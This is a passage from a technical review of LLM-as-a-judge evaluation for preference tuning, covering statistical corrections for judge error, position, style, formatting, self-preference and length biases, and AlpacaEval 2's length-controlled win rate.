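*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference on real win rates between three pairs of models, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The raw judge estimates were consistently off, and GPT-4o-mini overstated the win rate of Claude 4 Opus. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 90% intervals between 76 and 96 points wide, which rule out almost nothing. Basic prediction-powered inference narrowed them to between 35 and 44 points, which is still several times the size of a typical tuning gain.

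With the Rogan–Gladen correction, researchers can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, provided the errors depend only on which answer is better. Fiedler tested this shortcut and found it risky. The correction divides by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Fiedler simulated two models with a true difference of five points and a judge that was less reliable on one model than on the other, with a $J$ of 0.3 on the first. Once $J$ differed by 0.3 between the models, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

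Real data gave a similar result. Fiedler had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known solutions. For one judge, Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In one biology comparison, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. A difference near zero is necessary but, as Fiedler says, not sufficient. As the worked examples above show, a judge that errs on 15% of prompts in each direction and one that errs on 20% and 10% both have a $J$ of 0.7, yet a true 50% reads as 50% with the first and 55% with the second. For tuning, $q_0$ and $q_1$ need to be checked separately, on answers from both the old and the tuned model.

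Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether there was any gain. Feng, Shen and colleagues designed a test for such yes-or-no questions, although they use it to check whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. The test shifts the pass mark to allow for the judge's errors, then adds a margin for the uncertainty in measuring them. For a tuning gain on 805 prompts, with error rates of 20% and 10% estimated from 200 human labels, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require a judge-reported win rate of about 60%. A test that ignored the judge's errors would require 53%.

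The test keeps false alarms close to the chosen level when samples are reasonably large. However, in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, it missed more real successes than an ideal version that knew the judge's error rates exactly, and prediction-powered methods usually missed fewer than the test did. It handles only pass-or-fail verdicts, so MT-Bench's ten-point ratings would need a different version. Researchers also need to choose their judge on separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration sample would produce more false alarms.

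All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that some rule resolves their disagreements, and Feng, Shen and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. On MT-Bench, where two experts gave different verdicts about a third of the time, the corrected figure would depend on who did the labelling and how the researchers counted ties.

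## Experiments that alter the answers to expose a judge's biases

Agreement studies count a judge's errors but do not show what causes them. To find a cause, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep everything else the same, and ask the judge again. If the verdict changes by more than it would between two identical runs, that feature caused the change.

Swapping the order of two answers, or turning a bulleted list into prose with the same content, doesn't make either answer better, so any consistent change in the judge's verdicts shows bias. Inserting a false statement should lower the score, but nobody can say in advance by how much, so the judge's scores need to be compared with others, ideally those people give the same altered answers.

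Like other judge errors, a bias largely cancels out of the measured gain from tuning if it affects the model's scores equally before and after. For example, a bias toward bulleted lists inflates the gain only if tuning makes the model write more of them.

### The order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which gave them 80 pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders:

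| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1 favoured the first answer partly because of the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 no longer favoured the first answer, and it gave the same verdict in both orders 56.2% of the time. Adding three examples of good judgments to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues left the examples out of their main experiments because the longer prompt cost four times as much and might have introduced new biases.

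This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. In their 2026 audit of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues showed ordinary MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased, as GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and GPT-4o scored 0.045.

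Repeating the same run does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the audit, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. The largest bias measured was 0.04, but the two answers in each pair were identical, and a judge can detect that and declare a tie. The judges in the 2023 study also passed that test. Norman and colleagues' pairs of different answers are a better guide to position bias on a benchmark.

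Order also tends to matter more when the judge can't tell which answer is right. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs but on 25% of pairs in JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 13% and 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both very accurate on JudgeBench, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench.

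The usual way to correct for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, or to choose the order at random. Suppose people prefer the tuned model on 60% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of prompts, regardless of which model they prefer, and picks the first answer on the rest. The tuned model's win rate is then 0.8 × 60 + 20 = 68% if it always comes first, 48% if it always comes second, and 58% if each pair is judged in both orders. Using both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but a fifth of the verdicts still depend only on order, so the tuned model's margin above 50% shrinks from ten points to eight.

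Swapping the answers and treating contradictory verdicts as ties can lower a judge's score in studies that mark each verdict right or wrong, but it does no harm in a win rate. Soumik tested this rule on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, so a tie is always wrong. The rule lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels by 11.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.5. In a win rate, a tie counts as half a win, which is also what judging the pair once in a random order would give on average.

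Position bias is unlikely to create a gain on any of the three main benchmarks, because Arena-Hard uses both orders, AlpacaEval 2 randomises the order, and MT-Bench grades answers one at a time. It could still create a gain in a paper's own head-to-head test if the tuned model's answer always appears in the same position.

### Tone, formatting and inserted errors

The best-known experiment on style comes from Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They took the Arena-Hard answers of a Llama model with eight billion parameters that had been through DPO, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The last column of this table gives the share of the original score that each alteration cost:

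| Alteration | How it was made | Score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answer with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | The researchers changed one important fact | 13% |
| Concise | GPT-4o-mini made the answer as short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini made the tone rude and jeering | 96% |

Adding factual errors to a model's answers would lower a 40% win rate to about 35%, and making the answers sarcastic would lower it to under 2%. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style more weight than factual accuracy.

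The alterations were not equally severe, however. In the published example, a user asks for help with a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files. The original answer runs to dozens of lines, and the "wrong" version changes only one, to advise against normalising the data extracted from the PDFs. The sarcastic version, written under an instruction to "Try to annoy the reader", mocks the user almost from start to finish. Many people would also mark down the sarcasm more than one line of bad advice, and the experiment had no human raters for comparison.

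The concise version also changes more than style. GPT-4o-mini was told to keep the meaning but to cut "helpful tips" and remove comments from code, so a judge could reasonably prefer the fuller answer.

The penalty for errors may have been small because the judge detected the false line but gave it little weight, or because it missed the line. GPT-4o-mini is weak at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a kappa of only 0.33 on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' audit, so it may well have missed many of the errors. A fairer experiment would vary the number of false claims from one to ten and the amount of sarcasm from one sentence to a whole answer, and would show every version to people as well.

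Surface changes don't always raise a judge's scores. Feuer and colleagues also added references to the answers to make them look authoritative, which roughly halved the score. GPT-4o-mini's judgments often described the citations as unnecessary.

Soumik's formatting experiment gives clearer evidence of bias because it kept the content the same. Each pair had one version in markdown, with formatting such as headings and bullet points, and one in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

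This time, two people also judged 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two raters are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the highest judges' rates are far above it. GPT-4o's result also shows that formatting bias varies widely between judges. Soumik did not test GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in most tuning papers.

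A judge's biases about tone and formatting don't cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if tuning changes how the model writes, which it often does. Researchers could check for this by counting headings, lists and bold text in the answers from both versions of the model. If the counts barely differ, the judge's preference for markdown can't explain much of the gain.

### Separate criteria that merge into one

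To learn what improved, some researchers ask the judge to score several criteria. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. With four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

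This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because the models ranged from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and stronger models usually do better on most criteria at once. The judge's assessment of style may also reflect its overall assessment of the answer. The prompt defined good style as varied and conversational, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet the highest-scoring model was the DPO-tuned one, and its chatbot answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists and ends with a summary. A judge that applied the definition strictly should have marked that answer down for style.

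In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly four LLM judges' scores for different criteria were correlated on Arena-Hard. For most pairs of criteria, the correlation was above 0.93, so the correctness score added little information beyond the style score. Conciseness scores were distinct from the others but had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts.

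They also tested how well a judge's five scores predicted its own overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5, 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Turning off reasoning in the last two models raised their figures to about 60% and 90%. Some of the unexplained variation may be random, and some may come from preferences that are not in the prompt.

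The problem isn't visible in the leaderboard. After conversion to Bradley–Terry scores, the criteria explained 100% of the differences between models. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* takes this as a sign that the conversion conceals uncertainty. That is partly right, but averaging hundreds of verdicts would smooth out random variation under any scoring system. It is safer to conclude that a stable ranking doesn't show that the judge followed its instructions.

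Judges don't always merge separate criteria completely. In an analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found one general factor that combined correctness, completeness and style, and a smaller one made up mainly of correctness. Even so, higher correctness scores after tuning may only reflect a better overall impression. This effect doesn't cancel out, because a change in tone can raise the scores on all the other criteria.

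### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

A wrong answer can also mislead the judge. In the small maths test that included the bookshop bill, giving GPT-4 a reference answer cut its grading failures from 14 to 3 out of 20 trials. The test had only ten questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

A reference answer helps because GPT-4 writes it before seeing any mistakes in the answers it will grade. Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own answer first, but its prompt already contains the two answers it must grade. This is closer to the version of the maths test in which GPT-4 solved the problem and graded the answers in one session, and failed 6 times. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found that Arena-Hard scores changed little when the judge no longer wrote its own answer, at least with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Open-ended prompts may have no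 single reference answer.

Judges also differ in how readily they accept an answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as right or wrong. The wording of the prompt rarely changed the models' accuracy, but more detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Two equally accurate judges can therefore make opposite mistakes, with one tending to accept wrong answers and the other to reject right ones.

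When the same judge scores the old and tuned models with the same prompt, its general leniency mostly cancels out. But if the judge misses errors, it understates changes in correctness, so a method that removes mistakes gains too little and one that adds them loses too little. In Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, one false claim in every answer would lower a model's 40% win rate by only about five points. If tuning added those claims but also improved the style enough to gain six points, the win rate would still rise.

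### Favouring one's own answers

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges gave six models with the win rates from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also overrated some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had little data and the differences were small, so they could not tell whether the judges favoured their own answers. Rewriting one model's answer in another's style would test this, but it is hard to do without changing the answer's quality.

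A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to account for this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which serve as a proxy for the answers' true quality. It counts the amount by which the judge's scores exceed the gold judgments as bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out a remaining flaw. When a judge's own answer is worse than its rival's, the question was probably hard for that judge, so it may also grade the answers badly. A judge that chose at random would pick its own worse answer half the time and look biased, even if it had no preference for itself.

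Their control is to replace the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer to the same question. If $s(a, r)$ is the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over rival answer $r$, the self-preference on that question is

$$\Delta = s(a_{\text{own}}, r) - s(a_{\text{other}}, r),$$

where both $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{other}}$ are worse than $r$. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

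Some judges still favoured themselves. These are results on AlpacaEval prompts, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
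| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model performed close to chance. The largest made far fewer mistakes of this kind, but self-preference accounted for more than half of them. The average of 89.6% may therefore be too reassuring about the large models that usually serve as judges.

Other recent results conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges score models' selections rather than their writing, so that prose style and quality could not confound the result. Self-preference disappeared when the source of a selection was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

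*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the reverse with medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote the answers reduced the effect by about 8%, and removing the grading criteria left it in place for seven of eight judges. Judges favoured answers from related models about as much as their own.

The two results can both be right, because a judge can favour its own answer without recognising it. A model that recommends a treatment in its own answers will also approve of that treatment when grading. It may also give higher scores to familiar wording. Earlier work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Neither effect would show up in Chae and colleagues' blind test if the selections contained no wording familiar to the judge and no claims that it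 would also make.

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges other models' answers against its own, so self-preference would lower a model's win rate both before and after tuning. If the bias stays constant, it can shrink a gain but not create one. But if tuning makes the model write more like GPT-4, the bias against it could weaken, raising its win rate even if its answers are no better. This is a particular risk when a model related to GPT-4 labelled the training data.

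### Remedies tested in 2026

Better prompts can raise a judge's agreement with people without reducing its biases. Soumik's most successful method told the judge to score answers on five criteria and reason step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 65.0% to 69.5%. Agreement hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

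But Claude's bias towards markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with the same method. Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better, lowering the bias to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Using the same format removes the differences that trigger the bias, but it would also hide any real improvement in layout.

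Another approach is to train a judge to ignore irrelevant features. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first taught an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow written grading criteria. They then applied DPO to pairs of good and bad judgments, using cases where the order, length or format of the answers had changed but the meaning had not. Finally, they rewarded the judge when its scores for single answers were consistent with its comparisons between answers.

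The full training raised agreement with human labels on one test set from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement reached 75.7% without the DPO stage, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training. Agreement is a poor test of the DPO stage, though, because that stage was meant to remove bias. Yang and colleagues report reductions in some biases, but anyone using this judge in a benchmark would still need to test it on answers from tuned models.

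Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. They measure how much a judge's scores move when, for example, an answer's format changes. They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that

$$P\big(\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the original set of answers, $D'$ is the same set with one answer altered, and $M$ gives the adjusted scores. The chance that the alteration changes the adjusted scores by more than $\tau$ is at most $\delta$. On Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

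The guarantee covers only the set of answers tested and biases no larger than those measured. Despite the word "unbiased," it can also leave bias responsible for the same share of a tuning gain. The theorem allows the noise to be arbitrarily small, so when a judge is too sensitive to meet the limit, shrinking its scores brings it within bounds. Shrinking reduces real and false differences in the same proportion. If better formatting and better content each added two points to a model's score, halving the scale would leave one point from each, and formatting would still account for half of the gain.

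## Adjusting scores for answer length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers regardless of their quality. It is a particular problem for measuring preference tuning, because tuning often changes the length of a model's answers. If tuning makes them longer, a judge with this bias gives a higher score even if nothing else has improved.

Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias in 2023 with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list before the original, so a five-point list became a ten-point list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two of the 23 (8.7%).

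GPT-4 judged repetitive answers well, but repetition is easy to notice. A tuned model is more likely to add examples, caveats and background than to repeat itself, and GPT-4 judges reward those additions. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", its AlpacaEval 2 win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Telling the model to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%. Changing one line of the prompt therefore moved the score by as much as many tuning methods do.

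### How DPO changes answer length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that DPO lengthens answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations with an assistant and the other for summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers had favoured longer answers only slightly. In the conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data.

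On the conversations, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate.

Park and colleagues traced the growth to DPO's implicit reward, the quantity $\beta g(y)$ in its loss. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the tuned model's own answers, which were longer.

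They then added a length term to the loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta g(y_w) - \beta g(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The extra term lowers the loss when the winning answer is longer, which reduces that pair's influence on training, and it increases the influence of pairs with a shorter winner. With this term and a small $\beta$, models wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO models with a large $\beta$, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on conversations and nearly 15% higher on summaries. So, at least in GPT-4's judgment, DPO had taught the models something besides length.

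Later experiments on larger models show that preference tuning doesn't always lengthen answers. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the average length of its AlpacaEval 2 answers fell from 1,899 characters to 1,837. Meta had already tuned that model, and its answers were nearly as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, which average 2,049 characters, so it may have had little left to gain from length. The amount of training also matters. In *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), DPO on the same Llama model produced answers averaging 1,989 characters after one pass through the data and 2,284 after three, though the longer run also used different settings.

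### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate doesn't require anyone to rewrite the answers or judge them again. Instead, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the chance of a win, to the verdicts that the judge has already given:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

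The result, $q$, is the predicted chance that the judge prefers tested model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$. The model term is the general difference in strength between the two models. The length term divides the difference in length between their answers by its standard deviation $s$, then uses $\tanh$ to squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The weight $\phi_m$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values set how much that difficulty changes the tested model's chances.

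Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together, then fit the other values for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change old scores. To get the adjusted score, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and average over the 805 instructions:

$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x} \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

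Here is an example with invented numbers for a single instruction. Before tuning, the model term is −0.8 and the instruction term is −0.2. The two answers are equally long, so the predicted chance of a win is $\sigma(-1.0)$, or 27%, with or without the adjustment. Tuning raises the model term to −0.4 and makes the answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If $\phi_m$ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the predicted chance is $\sigma(-0.4 - 0.2 + 0.61)$, or 50%. The adjustment removes the length term, which lowers the predicted chance to $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35%. The raw gain is therefore 23 percentage points, and the adjusted gain is 8.

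The estimate of $\phi_m$ is the weak point. It comes from comparing instructions that the model answered at length with ones it answered briefly, and the two groups can differ in other ways. For example, a model may write little when it knows little, and the estimated effect of length would then include some of the effect of ignorance.

Dubois and colleagues tried an extreme version of this. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%, because shortness seemed to explain nearly all the losses. They therefore added a penalty that keeps $\phi_m$ small unless the data strongly support a large value. This lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. No one would release a model that answers this way, but the test shows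 that the adjustment can reward short, bad answers.

They also checked how far a change of prompt could still move the score:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Gap in points | Adjusted win rate, concise → detailed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% → 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% → 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% → 33.8% | 12.2 |
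| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% → 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% → 22.0% | 6.2 |

Dubois and colleagues report that adjusting for length reduced sensitivity to the prompt from 25% to 10%, relative to each model's score. In percentage points, the unit in which tuning papers report gains, the results are mixed. The score gap between concise and detailed answers almost disappears for Mixtral and shrinks from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but it shrinks only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1 and grows slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raises its adjusted score from 25.3% with the normal prompt to 30.3%. Some of that may be real improvement, since detail can be useful, but if tuning raises an adjusted score by five points, a sentence in the prompt might have done the same.

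### What the adjustment does to published gains

The adjustment can shrink a gain, enlarge it, or produce one that the raw scores don't show. These are AlpacaEval 2 results from Meng and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues:

| Comparison | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it, before and after SimPO | 1,571 → 1,833 | 38.1% → 65.9% | 51.1% → 72.4% |
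| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after DPO | 1,899 → 1,837 | 25.3% → 37.9% | 26.0% → 40.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO without and with length normalisation | 2,169 → 1,942 | 42.3% → 42.4% | 41.9% → 44.3% |

SimPO, in the first row, is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Gemma's answers became 17% longer with SimPO, and adjusting for length cut its gain from 27.8 points to 21.3. Llama's answers became slightly shorter with DPO, so its adjusted gain is a little larger than its raw gain.

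The last row is harder to interpret. Length normalisation divides $g(y)$ by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't dominate training because of their length alone. The judge picked the two models' answers equally often, but the second model's answers were 10% shorter, and its adjusted score is 2.4 points higher. That increase is fair if the goal is equally appealing answers in fewer words. It does not mean that the judge picked the second model's answers more often, though readers tend to interpret a higher win rate that way.

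The choice of score can also affect how far one method appears to lead another. When Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO over three passes through the data, SimPO led by 4.8 points on the length-controlled win rate but by only 0.6 on the raw win rate, which had a standard error of about 1.5 points. SimPO's answers were about a fifth shorter. Readers can see such differences when a paper reports both win rates and the average answer length, as theirs does.

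### Comparing answers of similar length

A more direct approach is to give the judge answers of similar length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each of the tested model's answers with the reference answer in the same range.

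They used it on Tülu 2, a family of open models released both with and without DPO:

| Size | Average words, before and after DPO | AlpacaEval win rate | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 |

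DPO made the answers about 40% longer, and between 68% and 84% of the gain in percentage points remained on AdapAlpaca, where the reference answers were similar in length. Those shares somewhat overstate how much of the gain is independent of length. GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers average 363 words, so the models do better against the shorter references even before DPO, and a point is easier to gain from a win rate of 8% than from 4%. DPO multiplied the win rate by between 2.1 and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but by only about 1.6 on AdapAlpaca. By this relative measure, length accounts for more of DPO's effect, but a real gain remains at all three model sizes.

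Matching is also imprecise. Answers of 210 and 390 words fall in the same range, so some of the remaining gain could come from length. The references may also differ in quality, because GPT-4 Turbo had to shorten some answers and lengthen others to reach the required length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### When extra length is useful

Both methods remove the effect of extra length, although a longer answer may be better because it contains more information. To separate length from content, Hu and colleagues tripled the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers by adding two copies of each. The longer answers' win rate against the originals fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Both findings fit GPT-4's good performance on the repeated lists and suggest that GPT-4 judges reward added information more than length itself.

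Whether added information is an improvement depends on what the reader wants. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer of more than 575 words to a much shorter one, and people preferred the shorter one. On average, though, people in the study liked detail. They compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three different prompts with the normal AlpacaEval references, and then with references of matching length:

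| Prompt | People, normal references | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates a result for answers of equal length, so people's votes with matched references are a better standard for it than their votes with the normal references. Hu and colleagues conclude that the adjustment is unreliable because of its large gaps from the votes with normal references, but those votes compared answers of different lengths, so the two should differ. Compared with the votes on matched references, the adjustment does well on detailed answers, where it is two points too low, but it is nearly six points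 too high on concise answers and more than nine too low for the last prompt. It seems to have removed some of the effect of quality along with the effect of length.

In a tuning paper, the raw win rate is better evidence that people would choose the tuned model's answers as written, since it was closer to their votes in all three rows. It can't show that tuning improved something besides length, and the adjusted win rate gives only a rough estimate of that improvement.

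Neither method controls for formatting. A tuned model may add headings and lists as its answers grow, and judges often favour these for their own sake. The regression has a term for length but none for formatting. It may remove some of the effect of formatting when the two increase together, but the effect stays in the score when formatting changes alone. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add a term for lists or other features. Matched references have the same gap, since two 300-word answers can be formatted very differently.

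Many results on the other benchmarks aren't adjusted for length. Meng and colleagues found that a method called CPO sometimes beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, as with a tuned Mistral model, where CPO scored 22.6% and SimPO 21.0%. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and they suggest that Arena-Hard's lack of a length penalty might be the reason for its wins. But SimPO led by 34.8% to 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, which also has no length penalty, so length alone doesn't explain CPO's result.

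### Whether newer judges still reward length

In their 2026 audit of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of length bias. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. They suggest that validation studies using standard pairwise prompts no longer need to emphasize length bias, but they caution that they used only one prompt and one measure of the bias.

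At face value, the result is reassuring. A correlation of 0.01 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival is about half a percentage point more likely to win. Given the random error in a sample of 2,391 comparisons, the true gain could be as high as two to three points, which is still modest.

A simple correlation does not control for answer quality. Suppose that in half the pairs, the longer answer comes from a weak model that rambles, and the judge picks it 30% of the time. In the other half, the answers are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time. The longer answer then wins half of all comparisons, and the correlation can be zero despite the judge's strong bias toward longer answers. Norman and colleagues cite Dubois and colleagues for their measure, but the regression in AlpacaEval 2 has separate terms for the model and the instruction,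 which the correlation lacks.

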